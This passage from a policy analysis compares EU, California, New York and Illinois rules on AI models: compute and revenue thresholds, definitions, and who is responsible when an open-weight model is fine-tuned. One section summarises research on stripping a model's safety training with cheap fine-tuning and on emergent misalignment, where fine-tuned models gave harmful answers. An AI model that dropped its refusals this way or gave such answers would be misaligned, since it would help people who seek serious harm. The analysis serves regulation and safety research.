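These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law, since some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that theirs did not count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell a violation from a lawful decision not to publish one. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The audited tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not cover them.

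Weak enforcement is also part of the explanation. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's consumer and worker protection department, which enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A better-run department would probably have found more violations, but it would still have had to establish how much weight each employer gave to its tool.

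Colorado's threshold is lower than New York City's, because a tool's output can bring it under the law without outweighing every other factor. That gives employers less room to argue that a ranking is out of scope. But employers will again make the initial judgement themselves. The 2026 act requires deployers to keep records for three years to show that they have complied. An employer that decides its tool has no material influence does not consider itself a deployer, so it may keep no records.

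## Thresholds of training compute and company revenue

Laws on hiring, lending and other listed uses take little account of how capable a system is. Other rules use training compute to identify the most capable models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 operations, and then use the developer's revenue to decide how many duties the developer has.

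### How large the thresholds are

A common rule of thumb for language models is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For models trained on 17 trillion tokens, the rule gives these results:

| Parameters | Training compute | Legal threshold at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | About 10^23 | The EU's indicative figure for a general-purpose model |
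| 100 billion | About 10^25 | The EU's presumption of systemic risk |
| 1 trillion | About 10^26 | "Frontier model" in the three states |

A developer can also cross a threshold by training a smaller model on more text. The European Commission prefers a compute threshold over separate limits on parameters and data, partly because compute combines the two in one number.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

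Article 51 of the AI Act gives two grounds for classifying a general-purpose model as having systemic risk. Either the model has "high impact capabilities", or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model that exceeds the compute threshold is presumed to meet the first ground, but its provider can try to rebut the presumption.

*Recital 111*, in the European Commission's online edition, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The compute total includes all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, such as the main training run, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training examples that another model writes).

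Developers plan how much computation they will use long before they train a large model, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold, which can be before training begins. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25, and explains how the provider reached it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold still has to track the total throughout the model's life, because further training could raise it above the threshold.

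To rebut the presumption, the provider must show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission wants to see actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises providers to add other relevant information, including the tools they expect the model to use. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because the model still has the risks they are meant to control. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

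The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to change as models improve. The developer in Case B, whose open-weight model took 3×10^25 operations to train, could therefore argue that newer models have surpassed it. A moving standard keeps the class small, but a model that could help someone attack a power grid in one year can still do so two years later, when better models exist. Unless defences have improved in the meantime, the model's rank among other models is a poor measure of its danger.

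The Commission also has to keep the threshold up to date. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as amended to July 2026, still gives the figure as 10^25. Article 51(3) lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. Better algorithms can justify lowering the threshold because developers need less compute to reach a given capability, but more efficient hardware can justify raising it because cheaper computing lets more developers pass 10^25 with ordinary models.

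### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk regardless of its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. According to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include the model's types of input and output (such as biological sequences), its benchmark results, its ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy, "the tools it has access to", and its market reach.

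This criterion is the only part of the size rules that mentions tools directly, and its wording is hard to apply because a model has no access to tools until a scaffold provides them. The criterion might cover only tools that the model's developer supplies, such as a web search running on its servers. It might also cover tools that customers commonly connect, in which case the Commission could consider products like the founders' agent in Case A. The second reading makes more sense for agents, since the developer of a model sold mainly for use in other companies' products may supply few tools itself.

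On either reading, the Commission designates the model, so the new duties fall on the model's developer. They start when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

Designation helps with models that are more capable than their training compute suggests, but it is slower than a threshold because the Commission first has to find out about such a model and then make a case for including it.

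### Frontier models and developers in three states

The state acts are the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), New York's RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and SB 315 in Illinois, whose official title is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They share most of their definitions:

- A foundation model is an AI model "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many distinct tasks.
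- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer.
- A frontier developer, in California and New York, is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Illinois uses the present tense, "trains, or initiates the training of".
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of" $500 million in the previous calendar year.

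Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
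|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large frontier developers |

The acts define a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model would contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". The last of these describes the conduct of an agent, but the acts place no duties on a company that builds agents unless it also trained a frontier model.

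According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, the first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computation for such models. The act also covered models made by distillation if the computation for them cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

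*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and reduced the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also removed the provision on distilled models from the definitions.

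Dropping that provision has left a gap for distilled models. The acts count the computation for "the original training run" and for changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. A distilled model has its own training run, so the computation that produced the larger model probably does not count. A developer could therefore build a model nearly as capable as a frontier model while keeping the counted computation well below 10^26 operations. In the EU, recital 111 also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that under the Commission's guidelines, a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model behind it did.

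### A model that the law calls a system

SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy" and can infer from its input how to generate outputs. California had already used this wording to define "artificial intelligence", and it came from the OECD's definition of an AI system. New York copied SB 53's definition. Both states therefore define a model as a kind of system, whereas the EU's AI Act treats a model as only a component of one.

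California's definition of "artificial intelligence model", read literally, covers the founders' whole agent, because the agent is an engineered system that infers how to generate outputs and its autonomy varies with its settings. This does not affect the founders, because they have not trained anything and so cannot be frontier developers.

The definition of "model" could affect a frontier developer that sells its own agent. If the model includes the scaffold and tools, adding a major new tool might produce a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and the developer would have to publish a new transparency report. If the model is only the weights and architecture, adding the tool would not require a new report.

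Other parts of the act support the narrower reading. "Deploying" a frontier model includes making it available for "combination with other software", and the definition of catastrophic risk has an exception for some harm that a model causes "in combination with other software". Both phrases would be strange if the model already included the software around it. The drafters seem to have borrowed a convenient definition without intending to regulate scaffolds.

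The Illinois act does not define "artificial intelligence model". It defines "artificial intelligence" by referring to another statute, *815 ILCS 550/5*, which also uses the OECD's wording. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, avoids the confusion by changing a few words, defining a model as an "engineered or machine-based component of a system".

By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover the definition of "artificial intelligence model".

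### What the revenue test adds

The revenue test applies only to companies that have passed the compute test. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that builds hundreds of agents on other companies' models is not a large frontier developer, because it has not used enough compute in training a model to qualify as a frontier developer. The revenue test reduces the duties of small companies that train very large models.

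The revenue threshold counts all revenue, so a retailer that trained a frontier model would qualify through its grocery sales. A start-up that had raised $10 billion from investors but sold nothing would not qualify, although it could afford a safety team more easily than many firms with revenue. New York's original spending test would have covered that start-up. The revenue threshold also lags behind a company's growth, because the acts use revenue from the previous calendar year.

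The revenue test has practical advantages. A company knows its revenue, and including affiliates stops a large group from avoiding the test by putting its model in a small subsidiary. In its findings, the State of California lists "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim. It also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, which may require more legislation.

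Anthropic, which develops frontier models, supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

### The three cases in numbers

| | Training compute | EU threshold (10^25) | State threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: what the founders add | None | Not reached | Not reached |
| Case B: the open-weight model before fine-tuning | 3×10^25 | 3 times the threshold | 30% of it |
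| Case C: each of the four models | 4×10^24 | 40% of it | 4% of it |
| Case C: all four added together | 1.6×10^25 | 1.6 times the threshold, but no single model reaches it | 16% of it |

The founders in Case A have no duties under any of these rules, even if the model they use was trained with far more than 10^26 operations. They arguably "deploy" a frontier model under California's definition when they sell their agent, because they make the model available to customers combined with other software. But the duties that come with deployment apply only to frontier developers.

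The same limit affects incident reports. Suppose the founders notice that a customer's agent has taken part in a cyberattack serious enough to count as a critical safety incident. Like any member of the public, they may report it but don't have to. California's SB 53 requires the model's developer to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, but doesn't require the founders to tell the developer.

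In Case B, EU law presumes that the original model is a systemic-risk model, but its developer has no duties as a frontier developer in the three states. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report critical incidents involving foundation models below the threshold, but this developer is not a frontier developer unless it has also trained a larger model. Separate rules for modified models determine how the fine-tuning affects the firm that removed the refusals.

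Case C depends on whether the training compute of the four models may be added together. Article 51 refers to a general-purpose model and the computation used for "its training", so each model has a separate total. Linking the models in a pipeline does not train any of them. The pipeline can therefore be a single high-risk system under the Commission's draft guidelines on recruitment tools, while its four models are counted separately for the compute threshold.

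If the builder had instead used 1.6×10^25 operations to train one mixture-of-experts model with four main sub-networks, it would count as a single model under the test that Sun and colleagues propose, and so would exceed the EU threshold. Yet it might rank applicants no better than the pipeline does.

Merging is a harder case. A developer can sometimes combine the weights of several trained models into one new model, for example by averaging them. The Commission lists merging among the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model begins and ends. If the builder merged the four models, there would be a good argument for counting all 1.6×10^25 operations, because all four training runs contributed to the new model's abilities and recital 111 refers to a "cumulative" amount. The argument does not work for a pipeline, in which each model keeps its own weights.

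This outcome is reasonable for a recruitment pipeline. The pipeline's main danger is unfair treatment of applicants, which the high-risk rules address and tests for help with biological weapons would not reduce. Counting the models separately would matter more if one model searched for weaknesses in computer networks, another wrote code to exploit those weaknesses, and the other two planned and checked the attack. Together, the models might do far more than any of them could alone, but the threshold would not reflect that added capability.

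### What the count leaves out

Training compute includes some of the computation that makes a model a good agent, such as reinforcement learning that teaches it to operate a browser. The scaffold, the tools, and any computation that takes place when someone uses the model add nothing to the total.

Suppose a model scores 70% on a reasoning test with a standard scaffold and 100% with a scaffold adapted to the model. Its training compute is the same in both runs, so both combinations fall on the same side of the threshold.

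The size of such a gap would depend on the model, the scaffold and the task, and could be larger or smaller for a dangerous skill such as breaking into networks. If a developer tested its model with a weaker scaffold, an outside firm might get better results from the model than the developer did.

One might try to repair the count by adding the computation at the time of use. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If an agent built on a model with 100 billion parameters works through 100 million tokens on a long job, it uses:

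2 × 10^11 parameters × 10^8 tokens = 2×10^19 operations

That is one five-hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. If the scaffold had the agent attempt the job 100 times and kept the best result, the total would still be one five-thousandth of the threshold, although the extra attempts might turn a likely failure into a success. Adding up all customers' use would give a much larger number, but it would measure the model's popularity more than its ability. A law meant to cover computation at the time of use would need a separate and much lower limit, probably for each task.

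### The case for counting compute

The European Commission, the clearest defender of compute thresholds, argues that training compute is reasonably easy for providers to estimate and considers a criterion that includes it "the most suitable approach at present". Developers can estimate the figure before training, so they can prepare tests, security measures and notices while they can still change their plans.

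When California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions, it has to consider whether developers can determine their status before training or deployment, how simple this is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because outsiders can only estimate the training compute of a closed model whose developer does not publish its size or data. Revenue is easier to check if a company publishes its accounts.

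Another advantage of compute is that it is hard to change by accident. A developer does not cross 10^25 because a customer wrote a better system prompt. This stability is valuable in a law that requires expensive risk assessments, but it is also why the threshold misses agents that become more dangerous through their scaffolds.

### Testing capabilities directly

Laws could instead regulate models by their capabilities. The EU Act already does this in principle, since its legal criterion is high-impact capabilities and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. Recital 111 says that benchmarks should supplement the compute threshold, and the Commission has the power to add them. A capability test would cover a small model unusually good at finding software flaws, and could leave out a large one that was not.

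One difficulty is that a developer cannot test a model before training it, and according to recital 111, people may understand its full range of abilities better once it is on the market. By then, the developer of an open-weight model can no longer recall the weights.

A capability threshold is also hard to apply because a model's score depends on how the tester runs it. If the threshold were 80% on some test, a model that scored 100% with an adapted setup and 70% with a standard one would exceed it only with the adapted setup. A developer could avoid regulation by choosing the weaker setup. The EU's Code of Practice addresses this by requiring signatories to test for the most that a model can do, but only after the model has been classed as having systemic risk. A law with a capability threshold would need the same requirement earlier, when deciding which models belong in that class.

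Benchmarks also go out of date as models improve. Once several models score close to 100% on a test, it can no longer show which is the most capable, so a regulator would have to keep replacing the test used for its threshold.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines reach, one of the criteria that measure a model's effects more than its skill. Reach matters because a flaw in a widely used model can cause the same failure in thousands of products. But a developer starting to train a model does not know how many users it will have, so reach works better as a reason to designate a model later than as a first test.

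These problems suggest using compute to decide who must test their models, and the test results to decide what else they must do. The EU's rules come fairly close to this, since a provider above the threshold can argue that its model should be exempt, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it. The definitions in the three state acts allow neither, so they exclude a model trained with 9×10^25 operations however capable it is, and cover a weak model trained with 1.1×10^26.

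### Regulating the company instead of the model

Laws could also attach duties to companies that develop advanced AI, whatever the size of each model. The state acts partly do this by requiring a large frontier developer to have one framework for all its frontier models, covering matters such as staff responsibilities, security and the developer's own use of the models. New York's original spending test came a little closer to this approach because it added up what a company spent on all its frontier models.

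A test based entirely on the company would make it harder to avoid duties by splitting a project into several models. It would also suit risks that depend on how a company works, such as weak protection against the theft of model weights. But revenue alone would bring in supermarkets and airlines, so the test would need another way to identify the relevant companies. Spending on AI research and computation is a better candidate, though companies have some freedom in how they classify their costs.

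Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that rules built around discrete models or systems will probably fail to address risks that arise when people deploy agents in real settings. Their argument supports more monitoring after release and clearer responsibilities along the supply chain. It supports a company threshold less, because the company that trained the model may have no part in deploying it.

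The founders' company is a problem for every version of the company test. It has two employees, little revenue and almost no spending on computation, because it rents access to the model over the internet. Tests based on company size are meant to exempt firms like this. The exemption is sensible if the duty is to assess the risk of a biological attack, because the founders could not do that competently. It is harder to justify for cheap measures within their control, such as limiting which files their agent can delete.

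## Fine-tuned open-weight models

Compute thresholds are easiest to apply when one developer trains a model and keeps control of it. In Case B, one company trained an open-weight model with 3×10^25 operations, and another used 10^22 more to stop it from refusing harmful requests. A law has to specify whether the modified version is a new model and which company is responsible for it.

Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act states that general-purpose models may be fine-tuned "into new models", but the Act does not specify when fine-tuning produces a new model. Article 25, under which a customer can become a provider, covers only high-risk systems. The Commission filled this gap in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models.

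### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion for such a change is:

Compute used for the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

The rule does not apply to the original provider or anyone working on its behalf. If they train the model further, the law treats the result as the same model. When customers fine-tune a closed model over the internet, it can be unclear who is modifying it, and the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor. In Case B, the firm has its own copy of the weights and clearly made the change.

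The usual rule of thumb for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) shows how much work the threshold represents. If the modifier retrains the whole model, the number of parameters is the same on both sides and cancels out:

Tokens used for the modification > 1/3 × tokens used for the original training

For a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, the modifier would need nearly 6 trillion more tokens. The Commission reasons that a company using that much new data should document it and account for any copyrighted material in it.

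The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would apply equally to small and large models. Training a large model on a given set of examples takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would be easier to reach with a large model. But the relative threshold also rises with the amount of original training data. If two models are the same size and one was trained on twice as much text, a company can use twice as much computation to fine-tune that one before becoming a provider.

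Modifiers who do not know the original training compute and cannot estimate it use a fallback figure. This is a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not.

| Original model | Threshold if the modifier knows the compute | Fallback threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Case B's open-weight model (3×10^25, systemic risk) | 10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| One of Case C's four models (4×10^24, no systemic risk) | 1.3×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |

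A modifier without the figure therefore faces a stricter test, 40 times stricter in the second row. Many modifiers may lack it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computational resources among the facts that providers must document for authorities, but not among those they must give to companies building on the model. Compute is easier to estimate for open-weight models because anyone can count the parameters, and the Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%.

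A company that passes the threshold has limited duties if the original model has no systemic risk. It must document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The company must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for models with systemic risk.

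### Case B under the rule

The firm in Case B used 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the 10^25 threshold (a third of 3×10^25). Even the fallback threshold is more than 300 times what it used. The firm is therefore not the provider of a general-purpose model, and does not have to test the modified model or tell anyone what it changed. If it offers the model through a chat window, it becomes the provider of an AI system and has transparency duties. If it only uploads the weights, it has not supplied a system or, under the guidelines, a new model.

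A regulator could argue that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider even below the one-third threshold. That figure is only "indicative", and the underlying test is whether systemic risk has changed significantly. It arguably has if a model that used to refuse to help with a cyberattack now agrees to. The Commission's own FAQ makes this argument difficult, because it describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed one-third. The guidelines also expressly allow exceptions to the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, but mention none for the one-third rule. A court could still disagree with the Commission, since neither document is binding.

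The original developer keeps its duties. The Commission moves duties to those who modify a model heavily on the grounds that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of their changes. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of lighter changes. It is easy to foresee that someone will remove the refusals from a popular open-weight model, so the developer in Case B should have assessed that possibility before release.

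The effects of other light changes are harder to predict. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no technique that would let a provider calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour. They doubted that one would appear soon.

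The rule has another gap when several companies work on a model in turn. The Commission's consultation draft also treated a modifier as a provider if its work pushed the model's combined compute past 10^25 operations, according to *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025). Hacker and Holweg approved of this test because it stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing development among themselves. The final guidelines do not contain it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 operations and another adds 2×10^24. The total of 1.1×10^25 is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the second company is not a provider because it used only 22% of the original compute.

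### Evidence on removing safeguards

Researchers have known for several years that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with little computation. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 models in half an hour or less on a single graphics processor, which can perform at most about 2×10^18 operations in that time. By the rule of thumb, the larger of the two models took about 6×10^24 operations to train, so the one-third threshold would be about 2×10^24, more than a million times what Volkov's method used.

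The models in that study are old, but later findings from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* and from Casper and colleagues support the same conclusion. Case B's 10^22 operations are therefore far more than a firm would need if it wanted only to stop the refusals.

Fine-tuning can also damage safeguards by accident. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on examples of insecure computer code. The models then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. The version based on GPT-4o did so about a fifth of the time on questions chosen to reveal the problem, so the figure does not indicate how the model would behave in ordinary use. Still, Hacker and Holweg reasonably conclude from this kind of research that the size of a dataset is a poor guide to how much it will change a model.

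Developers have begun to test the effects of deliberate tampering before they release a model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the company's gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and this result contributed to the decision to release the weights. The study shows that a developer can examine at least some hostile modifications in advance, but it cannot rule out that others will later develop better methods and apply them to the released weights.

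Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model may be a more lasting defence. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material relevant to biological threats from the training data. The resulting models resisted fine-tuning on hundreds of millions of tokens of that material much better than models whose safeguards were added after training. They could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, which matters for agents because they can look things up. The method is less suited to preventing hacking, because hacking and ordinary programming require much of the same knowledge.

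The harm a model without safeguards can do depends on its capabilities. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Performance in real attacks may differ from these test results, but they suggest that closed models' safeguards delay public access to a given level of skill by months. After that, someone can download a comparable open-weight model and remove its refusals.

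### The EU's exemptions for open-source models

The AI Act exempts providers of some open-source models from part of the rules for general-purpose models. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because releasing the weights reveals little about that data.

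To qualify, the provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission does not accept licences that limit a model to research or require large companies to obtain separate permission. The provider also may not charge for the model, and the Commission counts some indirect ways of making money from it as charging, such as offering it only on a website that carries paid advertisements. Many models that people call open-source may therefore not qualify.

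The exemption also does not apply to models with systemic risk. The developer in Case B used more than 10^25 operations to train its model, so it has the same duties as the developer of a closed model unless it rebuts the presumption of systemic risk. The firm that removed the refusals has no model duties under the one-third rule, so it does not need the exemption.

A developer might want to forbid such changes in its licence. The guidelines allow proportionate terms that restrict use where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, but they also require a right to modify the model without restrictions. A ban on removing safeguards restricts modification, so a smaller model with this ban in its licence might lose its exemption. A model with systemic risk is not exempt anyway, so its developer can include the ban freely. To enforce the ban, either developer would have to find the people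 who broke the licence and take them to court.

### Fine-tuning and distillation in US bills

US legislators have tried several approaches to models made from other models. The table applies three of them, and the EU rule, to Case B. It also shows what would happen if the original model had taken ten times as much computation and cost more than $100 million to train.

| Rule | Case B | Original model ten times larger (3×10^26) |
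|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Firm is not a provider | The same; the threshold rises to 10^26 |
| California's SB 53 | Neither company covered | Original developer covered, firm not |
| New York's RAISE Act as first passed | Neither company covered | Original developer covered, firm not |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Neither company covered | Original developer also responsible for the modified copy |

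SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer therefore cannot keep its own model below the 10^26 threshold by training it in stages. But a company does not become a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model, because the full definition in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) requires the person to have used, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. The firm in Case B is thus not a frontier developer, whatever model it starts from.

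The act's incident rules also do little to cover fine-tuned open-weight models. Critical safety incidents include unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury, but it is hard to call a modification unauthorised when the developer has published the weights under a licence that permits changes.

The distillation clause in the first version of New York's act would not have covered Case B's firm, even if the firm had started from a larger model. The New York State Senate limited the clause to smaller models trained from larger ones, to address companies that build a cheap copy of an expensive model. Fine-tuning does not make a model smaller, and 10^22 operations would cost a small fraction of the clause's $5 million minimum. New York removed the clause in 2026, following California's approach, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York's Frontier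 AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

When a developer distills a larger model into a smaller one, the European Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to train the larger model toward the smaller one's total. They do count the compute used to generate training examples with the larger model, unless those examples are publicly accessible, and this includes examples the developer discarded. When a developer merges models, the guidelines count all the compute used to train them. The builder in Case C would therefore exceed the threshold by merging its four models, but could stay well below it by distilling them into a fifth.

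California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which the legislature passed in August 2024 but which was vetoed, went furthest. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill's "covered models" included models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations. The fine-tuning threshold is 30% of 10^26, so it is close to the Commission's one-third when the original model is just above 10^26 operations, but it does not rise with the compute used to train the original.

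The bill also covered "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies fine-tuned below the limit, and copies combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives would cause or enable catastrophic harm. If Case B's model had been large enough, its original developer would have been responsible for guarding against the removal of its refusals. An agent like the one in Case A might also have counted as a copy "combined with other software", and the model's developer would again have had the duty.

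This approach gave responsibility to a company that had the money and expertise to reduce the risk, but could do so only before release. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected in 2024 that no developer could predict every use of its model, and warned that the bill would harm open-source work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it focused on the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened an expert group on frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The bill that followed, SB 53, has no equivalent of the "derivative" clause.

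### Measuring what has changed

A law could look at a modified model's behaviour instead of the computation behind it. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest two ways of measuring the difference. The first scores the original and the modified model on several broad abilities, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, and adds up the changes:

Distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + …

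The second compares the two models' answers to individual test questions. It uses a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree 80% of the time and would agree 60% of the time by chance, their similarity is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. A score of 1 means they always choose the same answer with complete confidence.

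Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method, because a general-purpose model is by definition one with broad abilities. But it would probably miss Case B. The firm changed which requests the model will carry out, not how well it reasons, so the distance could be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same, and they leave a measure of tendencies to future work. The second method could detect the change if the test included harmful requests, since the original model would refuse them and the modified one would not.

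They set no threshold for either method, leaving that choice to policymakers. They also consider substitutes that are easier to measure, such as compute, cost and the amount of data, but conclude that experiments would be needed to establish how well these predict changes in behaviour. They observe that adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one. The same amount of compute can therefore have very different effects depending on its purpose, which counts against relying on compute alone.

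Hacker and Holweg keep the compute test but add a second one, which they call consequence scanning. This is a structured review of what could go wrong because of a change. A company would become a provider if it exceeded the one-third threshold or if the review found major new risks. They then sort modifications by kind:

| Modification | Usual result | Exception or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting a document database | Not a provider | Unless the documents could contribute to a catastrophe, such as nuclear secrets |
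| Writing a system prompt | Not a provider | Unless it calls for hate speech, deception or similar harm |
| Light fine-tuning | Not a provider | Unless the data introduce serious bias or weaken safety limits |
| Changing weights to remove refusals | Provider | The risk increases even if the computation is small |
| Distillation | Provider of a new model | The developer has trained a separate model |

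Under this test, the firm in Case B is a provider. If the change affects systemic risks, as enabling the model to help with cyberattacks would, the firm also has the duties for systemic-risk models. Hacker and Holweg give a similar example of a company that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. They argue that without such a rule, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot, because the original developer did not make the change and a chatbot is not a high-risk system.

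Their test also reduces the incentive to choose a technique for legal reasons. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might avoid the AI Act, points out that a company using a high-risk system could steer it with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had made no substantial modification. The effect on the people concerned might be the same. A company could avoid a compute threshold in the same way.

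However, the test relies on the company that made the change to review it honestly. A company that deliberately removes a model's refusals is unlikely to report that it has created a major risk. Behavioural tests are easier for an outsider to repeat, at least when the modified weights are public.

### The burden on harmless modifiers

The Commission defends the one-third rule mainly by arguing that most people who modify models do nothing dangerous. A hospital might fine-tune a model on radiology reports, or a retailer might train one to answer customers in the company's style. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies making a small modification "should not be unduly burdened". If every modification brought legal obligations, thousands of small organisations would have to document models they did not train, and in some cases assess the risk of biological weapons.

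Lowering the threshold would make this worse and would not solve the problem in Case B. The hospital may well use more computation than someone who removes a model's refusals with a few dozen examples. A threshold low enough to include that person would include almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.

Hacker and Holweg accept part of this argument. They reject a rule that would presume every fine-tuned model is substantially changed unless tests show otherwise, because small companies could not carry out the tests. But their proposal still covers some fairly ordinary projects. In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then generates a false claim that a real person committed a crime. They would treat the company as a model provider because it should have foreseen the risk.

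A narrower rule could apply only to companies that supply a modified version of a systemic-risk model to others. Each company would test the model with the same set of harmful requests before and after modifying it. If the original refused 95% of them and the modified version refused 93%, the company would have nothing more to do. If the rate fell to 5%, the company would have to restore the safeguards or take on a provider's duties. The rule would need an exception for researchers who remove safeguards to study them. It would also do little about people who upload weights anonymously, though it would give websites that host models a clear standard for removing those models.

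Other proposals place the duty on the original developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists options such as limiting how much computation customers may use for fine-tuning, vetting them first, and revoking their access if they misuse it. These could work for closed models, because the developer runs the fine-tuning on its own servers. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't vet the people who fine-tune them or revoke their access, so any safeguard it is responsible for has to be in the model before release.

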